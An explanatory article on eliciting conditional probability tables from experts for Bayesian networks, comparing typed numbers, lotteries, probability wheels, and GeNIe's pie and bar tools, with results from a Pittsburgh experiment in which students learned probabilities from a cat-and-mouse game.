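# Eliciting conditional probabilities from experts: typing numbers versus graphical methods

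## What experts are asked for and how they can answer

Probability elicitation means getting an expert to state how likely things are in a form that a calculation can use. Many of its methods come from decision analysis, where models usually contain a handful of uncertain quantities and an interviewer can spend an hour on each. Bayesian networks, which came into use in the late 1980s, need far too many numbers for an interviewer to spend that long on each.

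A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are uncertain variables, and each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, the variables with an arrow into it. Multiplying these local distributions gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Software can use this product to work out, for instance, how likely a disease is once a doctor has entered the symptoms. Someone has to supply every local distribution, though not a probability for every combination of all the variables. Renooij (2001) writes in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* that databases are often incomplete, biased or too small, and that the results in research reports hardly ever match the conditional probabilities a network requires. Experts therefore often have to supply the distributions.

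### Counting the entries

Wang and Druzdzel (2013), in *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables*, illustrate the task with a simplified piece of HEPAR, a network for diagnosing liver disease. The variable Disorder has six possible values, each a liver disease. It has three parents: Alcoholism, Hepatotoxic medications (drugs that can damage the liver) and Gallstones. Each parent is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 parent combinations, and Disorder needs a separate distribution for each. The list of all eight is its conditional probability table, or CPT. Here is the half of it that covers patients without alcoholism, rounded to three places:

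| Disorder | No such drugs, no gallstones | No such drugs, gallstones | Drugs, no gallstones | Drugs and gallstones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active hepatitis | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| Active chronic hepatitis | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.157 | 0.417 |
| Toxic hepatitis | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| Alcoholic steatosis | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| Functional hyperbilirubinaemia | 0.204 | 0.038 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
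| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.366 | 0.417 |

The full table has 6 × 8 = 48 entries. Each column must sum to 1, so the sixth number in a column follows from the other five, and the expert is free to choose only 5 × 8 = 40. In general, a variable with r values, whose parents have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values, has

(r − 1) × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

free entries. The trouble lies in the product. A fourth yes-or-no parent would raise the count for Disorder from 40 to 80, and ten such parents would raise it to 5,120. Wang and Druzdzel remark that variables with as many as ten parents are not uncommon. The full HEPAR network had 94 variables, with 16 values for Disorder, and required over 3,700 numbers. A later version, HEPAR II, still needed more than 2,000 for its 72 variables, as Wang (2004) reports in *Building Bayesian Networks*.

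The expert can avoid some of this work. If gallstones don't change the probabilities for patients who drink heavily, several columns are identical and the expert can fill them in together. A modeller can also assume a simple rule for how the causes combine and ask the expert only for the numbers in that rule. Both shortcuts require the expert to accept an assumption about the domain.

### Wording the question

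Take one entry, the 0.157 for toxic hepatitis in the third column. An interviewer could ask for it in at least these forms:

- In notation: P(Disorder = toxic hepatitis | Alcoholism = absent, Hepatotoxic medications = present, Gallstones = absent) = ?
- In words: a patient takes drugs that can damage the liver, and has neither alcoholism nor gallstones. How likely is toxic hepatitis?
- As a frequency: of 100 such patients, how many have toxic hepatitis?

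The notation is compact, but Renooij warns that people who do not know it easily confuse the meanings of the two sides of the vertical bar. For example, an expert asked for the share of drug-takers who have toxic hepatitis can confidently give the share of toxic hepatitis patients who take the drugs, which is a different number.

The frequency wording removes the conditioning bar, and some psychologists credit it with reducing certain biases. However, two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, who supplied probabilities for a network on cancer of the oesophagus, often found it impossible to imagine 100 patients with the same characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers building the network therefore worded the questions plainly, without mentioning 100 patients. Even for common diseases, the difficulty probably grows with the size of the table,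 because each added parent narrows the group. With ten parents, the expert may never have met a patient who fits.

### Giving the answer directly

The simplest way for an expert to answer is to say or type a number, as a probability, a percentage or odds. The form of the number matters for rare events. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) observe in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* that people can usually distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than 0.01 from 0.001.

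With a marked scale, the expert marks a position instead of giving a number. The expert puts a small stroke on a printed line that runs from 0 to 100, and the interviewer measures how far along the line it falls. Some versions print words beside the percentages. A probability bar works the same way on a screen, where the expert drags the end of the bar to the chosen length. With both methods, the expert still has a quantity in mind and reports it.

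Many experts resist giving quantities at all. Staël von Holstein and Matheson wrote from years of consulting interviews that most people have difficulty with direct numerical judgements, and that many who prefer them later turn out to have little confidence in their first answers. This is practitioners' experience, not a controlled finding, but it explains why decision analysts worked so hard to devise methods in which experts never have to state a number.

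One such method, described in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 2013), accepts whatever statements the expert is willing to make and turns each into an equation or inequality. "Toxic hepatitis is likelier than active hepatitis in these patients" rules out some of the possible joint distributions, and "at most one in five" rules out more. The method then uses the remaining distributions to work out how plausible each value of the wanted probability is.

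### Inferring the answer from a choice

With gambles, the expert makes choices and the interviewer infers the probability from them. *Probability Elicitation for Bayesian Networks* (lecture slides by the same researcher, under the Polish spelling of his name, Drużdżel) describes the reference lottery, in which both options offer the same two prizes, a trip to Hawaii and a can of coke. Under the first option, the expert wins the trip if the event occurs, for example if the next patient of this kind has toxic hepatitis. Under the second, the expert wins the trip with a probability p that the interviewer sets. The interviewer raises p if the expert prefers the first option and lowers it if the expert prefers the second, until the expert has no preference.

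Let q be the expert's own probability for the event, and let v stand for how much the expert values each prize. Indifference then means

q × v(trip) + (1 − q) × v(coke) = p × v(trip) + (1 − p) × v(coke)

which rearranges to (q − p) × (v(trip) − v(coke)) = 0. As long as the expert likes the trip better than the drink, q must equal p. How much better makes no difference, and neither does the expert's taste for risk, because both options carry the same prizes. The expert has only said "this one" or "that one". To keep p itself from turning into a number to reason about, Drużdżel recommends showing it on a wheel.

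With other gambles, the answer also depends on how the expert values money. Renooij describes one in which the expert chooses between a lottery and a certain sum of x dollars. The lottery pays $10,000 if a patient's tumour is longer than 6 cm and $1 if it is not. If the expert is indifferent at x, the formula gives p = (x − 1)/9,999. A cautious expert who thinks the chances are even might be indifferent at $3,000. The formula then gives a probability of 0.30, which is 0.20 too low because the expert dislikes risk. Drużdżel's slides also include a pair of bets on rain. One wins $8 if it rains and loses $5 if it stays dry, and the other loses $8 if it rains and wins $5 if it stays dry. Indifference between them implies a probability of 5/(8 + 5), or about 0.38. This assumes that the expert values dollars won and lost in proportion to their amount, which is tolerable for stakes this small.

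The probability wheel began as another device for comparisons of this kind. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, set out the practice of their group at the Stanford Research Institute. The 1972 conference version, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, describes the wheel as a disc with a blue sector, a red sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer asks whether the expert would rather bet on the event or on the pointer landing on red, and changes the size of the red sector until the expert is indifferent. The red share of the disc is then the expert's probability for the event. The 1978 manual recommends starting with a sector that is much too small, then trying one that is much too large, so that the first choices are easy, and then gradually narrowing the gap.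 Spetzler and Staël von Holstein considered the wheel useful only for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because people cannot tell thin sectors apart. Of the 24 entries in the table above, 11 are below 0.1.

For quantities on a continuous scale, such as next year's sales, the interviewer can also fix the probability shown on the wheel and vary the sales figure. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* compared this with fixing the figure and asking for its probability. Fixing the figure was slightly more accurate and slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. In a CPT with discrete values, the events are already fixed, so the interviewer can only ask for their probabilities.

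### Why comparisons do not scale

All these comparisons take a long time. Staël von Holstein and Matheson estimated that a typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes for a single uncertain quantity. At that pace, the eight distributions for Disorder alone would take 4 to 12 hours. This estimate is somewhat high, because preparation took longer than questioning in about half of their interviews, and much of it would not need repeating for each column. But the method would still be impractical for the full HEPAR network, which would require more than 18,000 choices even if an expert needed only five to reach indifference each time.

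*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), the oesophagus project team's own account, reports that they started with lotteries and a numerical scale and found both infeasible for the number of probabilities they needed. Renooij mentions another problem with lotteries, which is that a doctor could have to imagine winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies. The scale's failure is notable because Renooij counts speed among the advantages of scales. Experts presumably spend some of the time understanding the question, and no answering method can reduce that time.

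In most software, Wang and Druzdzel explain, the wheel is now a pie chart with one sector for each value of the variable, and the user drags the edges until the areas look right. Instead of comparing bets on a spin until they are indifferent, experts draw the probabilities directly, much as with a bar, and see the whole distribution at once. Arguments for the original wheel therefore do not necessarily apply to the pie chart. Even the original may have been less indirect than it looked, since Renooij reports the objection that experts can see through the bets and realise that they are simply estimating the share of red.

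### What a good answer is

Three easily confused properties can make an elicited probability good. Fidelity is how closely the recorded number matches what the expert believes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated expert gives many events a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent of them occur. Coherence is agreement with the laws of probability, such as the rule that each column of a CPT sums to 1.

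An answer can have any one of faithfulness, accuracy and coherence without the others. A doctor who believes the probability of a disease is 0.3 and types 0.3 has answered faithfully, even if only one such patient in ten has the disease. A doctor who believes the probability of the disease is 0.6 and the probability of its absence is 0.5 has incoherent beliefs, because the two sum to more than 1, and a faithful record of them is incoherent too. A program that rescales the pair to 0.55 and 0.45 restores coherence, but it stores two numbers that the doctor never gave.

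Fidelity also requires that the expert have a definite belief to report. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein assumed this when they defined bias as a discrepancy between a person's responses and that person's underlying knowledge, which they took to be stable. Drużdżel's slides offer some support from experiments by the psychologist William Estes, in which people repeatedly guessed which of two lights would come on. When green came on 30 per cent of the time and red 70 per cent, people ended up guessing green about 30 per cent of the time, even though always guessing red would have won more often. So people do learn frequencies that they see repeatedly. The experiments give much less reason to think that a doctor has a definite belief about a combination of parent values she has met only twice. In such a case, the method of asking may partly create the number it is supposed to record.

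### How researchers judge a method

An answering method can improve fidelity more directly than any other property, but nobody can observe fidelity. In *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities*, Wang, Dash and Druzdzel sort earlier comparisons by what researchers measured instead.

Some researchers asked experts which method they preferred. Their answers are evidence of a method's quality only if people give better answers with a method they like, and Wang and colleagues knew of no test of that assumption. People may like a method because it is simple or familiar, and neither guarantees accuracy. Preference still matters, because an expert who dislikes the method may not finish a table of 5,120 entries.

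Other researchers compared people's answers with known ones. In a 1978 study, for example, Lichtenstein and co-workers asked people how often various causes of death occur and checked their replies against actuarial records. When an answer is wrong, this comparison doesn't show whether the person held a false belief or reported a true one badly.

The remaining option is to build the whole network and test how well it predicts, as the oesophagus team did. This tests what the network's user ultimately cares about, but the result depends on the expert's knowledge as well as the quality of the elicitation. An excellent doctor can make up for a poor method, while one who is wrong will give wrong numbers however good the method is. Wang also points out that some probabilities affect a network's performance much more than others, so a network can predict well even when many of its numbers are badly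 off.

Having the same experts answer the same questions by each method helps a comparison, because their knowledge is then the same throughout. But judging the answers against the true frequency can still favour the method that records beliefs less accurately. Suppose an expert believes a probability is 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7. Typing records 0.9, an error of 0.2. A scale that draws people's marks towards the middle records 0.8, an error of 0.1. The scale scores better even though it misreports the expert's belief, and it would score worse than typing if the expert had correctly believed 0.7.

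## How the graphical tools work and what perception research predicts

Wang and Druzdzel designed their graphical tools in 2000 for version 2.0 of GeNIe, a University of Pittsburgh program for building Bayesian networks and decision models. The expert picks a parent combination, such as drugs but no gallstones or alcoholism, and a pane opens showing the probabilities of the six liver diseases. They appear either as slices of a pie or as horizontal bars on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expert can drag the slices or bars to change them.

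The expert can label the slices or bars with disease names alone or with names and percentages. Wang and Druzdzel expected names alone to encourage qualitative judgement without interference from numbers, while percentages let the expert see exactly what the program will store. They placed the pie's labels around the rim so that the expert wouldn't have to match colours to a separate legend. Thin slices are still a problem because GeNIe hides a label that overlaps its neighbour. For patients with gallstones who take no such drugs, three adjacent slices together fill only 8 per cent of the circle, so their labels would probably overlap. Wang and Druzdzel cite a textbook recommendation to use pies for fewer than five slices, but Disorder has six even in the simplified network.

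### Moving one probability and keeping the rest

When one slice grows, the others have to shrink to keep the column's sum at 1. GeNIe shrinks them in proportion, except for any that the expert has locked with a right click. Suppose the expert moves one outcome from p to p′ while the locked outcomes total L. The other unlocked outcomes had 1 − L − p to share between them and now have 1 − L − p′. Each of them therefore changes to

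new value = old value × (1 − L − p′) / (1 − L − p)

If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the expert drags the first to 0.6 with nothing locked, the tool multiplies the other two by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which lowers them to 0.24 and 0.16. If the expert has locked the second outcome at 0.30, the tool multiplies only the third, by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which lowers it to 0.10.

Proportional shrinking makes sense for an expert who has changed her mind only about the first outcome. The second was one and a half times as likely as the third, and it still is. It works badly for an expert who already had a number in mind for the second outcome. Suppose she wants 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and her program has no locks:

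| Move | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Drag the first to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Drag the second back to 0.3 | 0.553 | 0.300 | 0.147 |
| Drag the first back to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.268 | 0.132 |

Each correction disturbs the one before it. The errors get smaller, but she could need many more corrections, whereas with the second outcome locked she needs only one move. Wang and Druzdzel found this frustrating in the pie charts of earlier programs and added the locks for that reason. They report no survey of experts, but their complaint is plausible given the table. The side effects can also make the recorded probabilities misrepresent the expert's beliefs, since an expert who doesn't notice them leaves in place a 0.24 that she never chose.

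Locks limit how far the expert can move the remaining outcomes. No unlocked outcome can exceed 1 − L, where L is the total locked probability, and once she has locked all the outcomes but one, the last cannot move. If she drags an outcome to 1 − L, the other unlocked outcomes fall to zero and their old proportions are lost. If she then drags it back, the formula for rescaling the others gives 0/0, so the program needs another rule for sharing out the freed probability.

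Microsoft's program MSBNx does not use locks. It lays the bars of a distribution end to end in a single strip, with dividers between them. According to its help page *Performing Standard Assessment*, moving a divider to the right lengthens the bar just to its left and shrinks all the bars to its right in proportion. Bars further to the left stay the same, so an expert who works from left to right never disturbs a finished answer. Starting again from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she moves the first divider to 0.6, which leaves 0.24 and 0.16, and then moves the second until the middle bar measures 0.30. The third bar is now 0.10. But if she later changes the first bar, all the bars after it will change too.

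### How well people read pies and bars

Wang and Druzdzel offered both pie and bar charts because of experiments on how people read them. They cite Cleveland and McGill (1984), Simkin and Hastie (1987), and Hollands and Spence (1992 and 1998) for the finding that people judge a part's share of the whole more accurately from a pie chart, but compare parts and notice changes more accurately from a bar chart.

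Experts make both kinds of judgement during elicitation. They judge shares of the whole ("about a fifth of these patients have chronic hepatitis") and compare parts with each other ("chronic hepatitis is about twice as common here as toxic hepatitis"). Wang and Druzdzel observe that some experts find shares of the whole hard to judge, and often take a larger value as a reference point and compare the smaller ones with it, which favours bars. The scale from 0 to 1 also shows the whole, which ordinary bar charts don't, so the pie chart loses some of its advantage.

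The case for bars rests mostly on Cleveland and McGill's ranking, in which people judge position and length faster and more accurately than angle and area. Such rankings usually come from asking people to estimate the ratio between two marks. If one bar is 80 per cent as tall as another and a viewer says 85 per cent, the error is 5 percentage points. *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (McColeman, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces typical results from 50 participants, who estimated ratios more precisely from bar charts than from the areas of bubbles. Bars that start from a common baseline are also easier to compare than bars that start at different heights. GeNIe's bars should therefore be easier to compare than those of MSBNx, where each bar starts at the end of the previous one.

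Wang and Druzdzel kept their charts flat because, in experiments they cite, people judged relative sizes less accurately from three-dimensional pies than from flat ones, and took longer with three-dimensional bars.

### Does reading a chart predict producing one?

In all these experiments, people looked at a finished chart and reported a number. An expert with a draggable chart instead starts from a belief and adjusts the chart until it looks right.

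McColeman and colleagues tested something closer to this. They showed psychology students two, four or eight values for three-quarters of a second. After a blank screen lasting a quarter of a second, the students redrew the values with the mouse in another part of the screen. Each student saw three of six kinds of chart, which included bars on a common baseline, bars at different heights, bubbles and tilted lines. The researchers analysed 28,602 responses from 49 students.

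Cleveland and McGill's ranking did not hold, even with only two values. Both kinds of bar still tended to produce less bias and smaller errors than most of the alternatives. Bubbles gave more consistent but more biased answers. The number of values the students had to reproduce and the size of each value had about ten times as much influence as the kind of chart. An average student had an estimated 0.92 probability of being less biased with two values than with eight. Students drew small values too large and large values too small, and were least biased for values around 0.4 or 0.5.

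If experts made the same errors as the students, the small probabilities in a CPT would come out too high. There is good reason to doubt that they would, because the students were working from memory, while an expert filling in a column can see the whole chart. McColeman and colleagues suggest that people fall back on values near the average when memory fails.

The experiment also provides little evidence about pies. Its test of angle used tilted lines, which students rotated by moving the mouse up and down, a gesture the researchers thought was harder than dragging a bar to a height. When the correct answer was 180 degrees, about 46 per cent of the responses stayed at the starting value of roughly 0 degrees, apparently because a line looks flat at both angles. The researchers treated the two angles as the same in their analysis. They also suspected that always dragging upwards from zero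 had made some answers too small. In elicitation, an expert's answer could likewise depend on where the bar started.

A deeper problem with using any copying task as a stand-in for elicitation is that it can miss errors that would matter when drawing a belief. Suppose an expert sees every slice as a fifth larger than it is, so a slice of 25 per cent looks like 30. When she wants to draw 30 per cent, she stops at 25. Yet she copies a 25 per cent slice accurately, because she sees the original and the copy with the same distortion, so the copying task mostly tests her memory and mouse control.

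A bar's shape can also matter. In *Truth or Square*, Ceja, McColeman and colleagues (2020) asked people to reproduce the height of a single bar. Participants drew wide bars too tall and tall bars too short, but showed no consistent bias with square ones. They seemed to remember every bar as a little squarer than it was. This is again an effect on memory, but if it carries over to elicitation, the same probability could look slightly different in different windows, because GeNIe resizes its charts to fit the pane.

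Perception research gives some reason to expect bars to do better than pies when experts compare outcomes with each other, but little reason to expect an advantage of a particular size. In Wang and Druzdzel's experiment, experts were faster and more accurate with bars than with the pie. Perception matters less when the chart shows percentages, because an expert who misjudges a slice can read the number and correct it. The chart then becomes another way of entering a number, and any benefit would have to come from something else, such as seeing the whole distribution or letting the program keep the total at 100%.

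### Very small probabilities

A bar 200 pixels long can change only in whole pixels, so the probability moves in steps of 1/200, or 0.005. Two of the 24 entries shown earlier from the HEPAR table are 0.004. The expert has to enter these as either 0.005 or 0, and 0 is a much worse error. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a disease whose probability starts at zero stays at zero whatever symptoms the patient has.

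A pie of the same width allows slightly finer steps in theory, about 0.0016, because its rim is about 628 pixels long. But the expert still has to see the difference between steps, which was already hard with thin sectors on the physical wheel.

Larger charts help only up to a point. Wang and Druzdzel give the example of 0.000001 and 0.00001, which differ tenfold. A bar would have to be a million pixels long, or about 250 metres on a screen with 100 pixels to the inch, to show the smaller value as a single pixel. Experts using GeNIe 2.0 have to type such values.

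To fix this, they recommend a logarithmic scale, from work by López Gómez in 1990, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. If 200 pixels cover the range from 0.000001 to 1, every factor of ten takes up about 33 pixels, so 0.00001 is easy to tell from 0.000001. Each pixel changes the probability by about 7 per cent of its value, which makes the steps small for rare events but large for common ones. The next position above 0.5 is about 0.536, a step seven times as large as on the ordinary bar.

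A logarithmic scale also loses the main perceptual advantage of bars. On this scale a probability of 0.1 gets a bar of 167 pixels and a probability of 0.01 gets one of 133, although the first event is ten times as likely, so experts who compare lengths would be badly misled. The scale cannot show zero, and it cannot separate probabilities close to 1, since 0.999 and 0.9999 fall on the same pixel. Using the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), would stretch both ends equally, but that scale is even less familiar. It seems better to keep the ordinary bar for most entries and switch scales only for rare events.

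MSBNx can also display probabilities as odds. It sets the smallest non-zero value to 1 and scales the others in proportion, so a fan belt with probabilities of 0.97 for sound and 0.03 for loose appears as roughly 32 to 1. This resembles the "1 in 100" wording that Staël von Holstein and Matheson found easier for rare events. The bars beside the odds still show probabilities, so thin slivers remain a problem.

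### Finding the right column

An expert has to find a column before filling it in. When Wang and Druzdzel reviewed the programs available in 2000, they found five layouts, each with its own difficulty:

| Layout | Program | Difficulty in a large table |
|---|---|---|
| Flat table, one column per parent combination | GeNIe 1.0, Hugin | The expert scrolls back and forth to find a column |
| List, one row per parent combination | Netica | The expert has to work out how the parents are nested |
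| Drop-down boxes, one for each parent | MSBN | Only one distribution is visible, and the expert may forget some combinations |
| Separate tables for parents and probabilities | Ergo | The expert has to keep switching attention between the two |
| Tree, always fully expanded | DPL | The tree shrinks to fit the screen until nobody can read it |

Any of these layouts would work for the eight columns of Disorder. A variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 columns, and at that size the layout probably affects how long the work takes at least as much as the choice between typing and dragging. Wang and Druzdzel mention a 1994 observation by Watts that people working with very large spreadsheets got lost and drew maps on paper.

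Their main solution was a collapsible tree called the CPTree. Its first level has a branch for each value of one parent. Each of those branches then splits by the values of the next parent, and so on. A path from the root to a leaf represents one combination of parent values, and each leaf has a row of probabilities beside it. Experts can close the branches they aren't using and open a pie or bar chart for the one they are.

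The tree can also reduce the number of questions. Suppose the parents appear in the order gallstones, alcoholism, drugs. If the expert stops at the branch for gallstones without alcoholism and answers there, the answer applies to patients in that group whether or not they take the drugs. She is then assuming that the drugs make no difference in this group, which modellers call context-specific independence. If there were five yes-or-no parents below the selected branch, one answer would fill 32 columns. How many questions this saves depends on the order of the parents, because a branch can skip only those below it. GeNIe 2.0 therefore lets the expert rearrange them. Users of the earlier version had also found its order counterintuitive, because it often didn't follow time or cause.

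Sometimes identical columns lie on different branches. In the HEPAR fragment, among patients with gallstones, those who take the drugs but are not alcoholic have the same distribution as those who are alcoholic but don't take the drugs. The expert can select both branches and fill them in together.

A tree takes up a lot of screen space, so Wang and Druzdzel also built a shrinkable table, the sCPT. It looks like an ordinary flat table, but double-clicking a heading hides all the columns beneath it. It offers nearly the same functions as the CPTree and fits more numbers on the screen. They thought some users would still understand the structure more easily from the tree.

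Neither view clearly distinguishes finished columns from untouched ones. GeNIe 2.0 gives every new variable equal probabilities to keep the network valid at every stage, and Wang and Druzdzel admit that the program does not clearly show which numbers an expert has supplied. In their example, the HEPAR fragment lists all six diseases at 0.167 for patients with all three causes. The expert may have judged the diseases equally likely, or may never have reached that column. According to *Risk Assessment and Decision Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, another program, AgenaRisk, also fills new tables with equal values. These starting values may also pull later answers towards them. Leaving untouched cells blank or giving them a different colour would at least remove the ambiguity.

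### What programs offer

GeNIe is still in use in 2026. The company BayesFusion builds its commercial software on it, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *BayesFusion, LLC* page. Two other programs handle graphical entry differently. In MSBNx, the expert can type a number or slide a bar in the same table, and can select several rows and edit them together. Clicking on "Above Freezing", for example, selects every row with that temperature. Elicitor, an extension to the BlackBox programming environment, is closer to the old interview. According to BlackBox Component Builder's *Probability* page, the expert makes the same choice between bets as with the original wheel, but can use a shaded bar or sample instead of the disc. The expert moves the shading with the mouse or arrow keys and sees the probabilities only after a double click.

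Tools other than GeNIe also use trees. Microsoft Research (2001) presented MSBNx's Asymmetric Assessment Tool as a way to avoid specifying redundant probabilities, and *Details of Asymmetric Assessment* describes the tool's tree pane. BayesCube accepts either a table or a decision tree for each variable.

In other tools, users ordinarily type into a table. Uusitalo's *Intro to Hugin with exercises* (2006) directs students to Hugin's Tables pane, and the companion notes, *Intro to BNs*, recommend built-in functions and statistical distributions that can generate a table from a formula. Analytica users type numbers or expressions into an edit table (*Custom discrete probabilities*). A web tool from the University of Dundee works similarly, with a row for each parent combination (*User Guide*). BEKEE, a web application sold by the retailer reach.dog, instead changes who fills in the table. It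 collects answers from experts separately, so that the group does not sway them, and links those answers to the program BayesiaLab.

When probabilities are typed, either the user or the program has to make them sum to 1. The Dundee tool requires the user to do it. MSBNx fills in the second number when a variable has only two values, but with three or more it accepts whatever the expert types, even a probability of 2, until she has it rescale the row. In TreeAge Pro, a decision-tree program, the user can type "#" for one branch, and according to TreeAge, the program then gives that branch the remaining probability.

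This works until the others add up to more than 1. TreeAge's *Fixing probability errors with normalization* gives an example with 0.5 and 0.6 on two branches and "#" on the third. With automatic rescaling on, the first two become about 0.45 and 0.55, and the third becomes 0. The probabilities now sum to 1, but the third outcome is impossible in the model because the first two entries were slightly too large.

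## The Pittsburgh experiment with a Bayesian network

Nobody can observe fidelity in real experts, so Wang and colleagues trained their own. They invented a small world that 28 graduate students could learn about only from a computer game, and they recorded everything each student saw so they could work out what that student had reason to believe. The students then gave the same probabilities by typing them, by using GeNIe's pie chart (which the researchers call the probability wheel) and by using its bars.

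### The game and the table

A cat stands on a row of 12 squares and has to reach a mouse on the left or right of the screen. The mouse is yellow or grey, and the cat is in one of four moods, each with its own picture. The student clicks a "move" or "go" button and the cat takes a step, but the student doesn't choose the direction. The chance of a step to the left depends on the mouse, the cat's mood and the button. After each step the mouse may change colour or switch sides, and the cat's mood may change. A catch earns points and a celebratory sound, and a new round starts.

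A Bayesian network with five variables generated all this. Wang and colleagues filled its tables with random numbers, so knowledge of real cats didn't help. They chose "move" and "go" because the words mean nearly the same thing. To make the students watch, they froze both buttons for half a second after every click, since pilot players had found longer delays boring. Half an hour of play typically produced 400 to 800 records per student, each giving the values of all five variables.

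Each student then saw the network's graph and used all three methods to fill in one CPT, for the direction of the cat's step. The researchers varied the order of the methods between students so that practice wouldn't favour any one method. The students were taking an introductory course in decision analysis. They got course credit for taking part, and could earn more with high game scores and accurate probabilities.

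The table for the cat's step was small, and each column needed only one free number because the cat can only go left or right. Wang puts the whole network at about 25 parameters, so the step probably depends directly on only three of these four variables: the mouse's colour, its position, the cat's mood and the button. With all four as parents, this table alone would have 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 columns. If the cat's mood is one of the three, the table has 16 columns.

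### The reference standard

To score the answers, the researchers calculated what a Bayesian learner would believe after watching the same game. For one parent combination and one outcome k, that learner's probability is

(α + N_k) / (Σα + N)

Here N is the number of times the student saw the combination, and N_k is the number of times outcome k followed. The α values represent the learner's opinion before the game as imaginary earlier sightings of each outcome, and Σα is their total. If the α values are equal, the learner starts out thinking left and right equally likely. The larger they are, the more evidence it takes to change her mind.

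Suppose a student meets one combination ten times, and the cat steps left in eight of those times. Wang used three settings of α. With α = 5, the reference value is (5 + 8)/(10 + 10) = 0.65. With α = 10, it is 18/30 = 0.60, and with α = 0.0001, it is almost exactly 0.80, the observed frequency.

Suppose the network's probability for a step to the left is 0.55, and the student saw eight out of ten partly by luck. If she believes 0.8 and types 0.8, she has recorded her belief perfectly. Comparing her answer with the network would still give an error of 0.25, while comparing it with the frequency in her own records gives no error. This standard therefore comes closer to measuring fidelity than a comparison with the truth does, because it doesn't count an unrepresentative half-hour of play as error.

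The reference value can still differ from a player's actual belief. It is what a player would believe if they began with the chosen α, noticed and remembered every step, and learned about each combination separately. Real players forget things and presumably also generalise. For example, they might decide that angry cats mostly go left and apply that to combinations they have hardly seen.

Wang and colleagues supported the assumption about memory by citing a 1976 paper by Estes for the claim that people learn frequencies with "amazing precision". But Estes added that predictions stayed close to the actual probabilities when the different cues came up equally often, and could be "grossly out of line" when some cues were more common than others. Some combinations in the game were almost certainly more common than others, because every round began with the yellow mouse on the left and a student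 trying to score points had reason to keep clicking whichever button seemed to work. This casts doubt on the assumption but doesn't refute it, because Estes was writing about what people predict, which can differ from the probabilities they would state.

More recent measurements also suggest that learning from a stream of events is quite imprecise. In the second experiment of *Further perceptions of probability*, 60 people watched draws from a box and used a slider to track the probability of a blue ring. Their mean error was between 0.16 and 0.31, depending on what the researchers had told them and how much effort the slider took. The task was harder than the cat-and-mouse game because the probability kept changing, but easier because people followed only one probability and answered after every draw.

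### The results

For each student and method, the researchers computed the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the answers and the reference values. Wang's thesis has the most complete figures. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across students.

| | Typing | Wheel | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, α = 5 | 0.0850 (0.0448) | 0.0786 (0.0384) | 0.0758 (0.0383) |
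| MSE, α = 10 | 0.0744 (0.0431) | 0.0685 (0.0376) | 0.0663 (0.0371) |
| MSE, α = 0.0001 | 0.1283 (0.0520) | 0.1217 (0.0462) | 0.1182 (0.0468) |
| Time in minutes | 6.9 (2.3) | 6.6 (4.1) | 4.9 (2.1) |

The bar comes first and typing last in every row. Wang compared the methods in pairs with one-tailed paired t tests, which gave these p values:

| | Bar against typing | Wheel against typing | Bar against wheel |
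|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, α = 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| MSE, α = 10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| MSE, α = 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Time | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

### How much faster?

Wang and Druzdzel first reported the results in 2000, in the paper that introduced their tools. They described the bar as 41% faster than typing and 35% faster than the wheel. The 41% is correct as a comparison of speed, because typing took 1.41 times as long as the bar (6.9 minutes against 4.9). The bar took 29% less time than typing and 26% less than the wheel, though many readers will assume that 41% is the reduction in time.

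The 2001 paper by Wang and colleagues gives a p value of 0.007 for the difference in speed between the bar and typing, but the thesis gives 0.0005 for that comparison and 0.007 for the bar against the wheel. The thesis is almost certainly right. Given the means and standard deviations for the 28 students, a p value of 0.007 for the bar against typing would require a correlation of about −0.6, meaning that students who were quick with the bar tended to be slow at typing. A p value of 0.0005 requires only a weak positive correlation of about 0.2, which is much more plausible. The researchers probably copied the figure for the wheel by mistake in 2001, and the correction strengthens the evidence that the bar was faster than typing.

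The later reports show no significant advantage for the wheel over typing in speed (p = 0.37) or accuracy (p = 0.07). In 2000, Wang and Druzdzel had written that each graphical method differed significantly from typing in both. Wang's thesis repeats that claim in the chapter on the tools and gives the p values that contradict it in the next chapter. Times varied most with the wheel, so perhaps a few students struggled with it.

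If the table had 16 columns, the bar saved about 7.5 seconds on each. It seems likely that this is because the end of a bar is easier to put in the right place than the edge of a slice. The program's arithmetic might also explain part of the saving, since moving one bar sets the other automatically, while a student who types may have to enter both numbers. But the wheel also sets the other value automatically, and it saved hardly any time.

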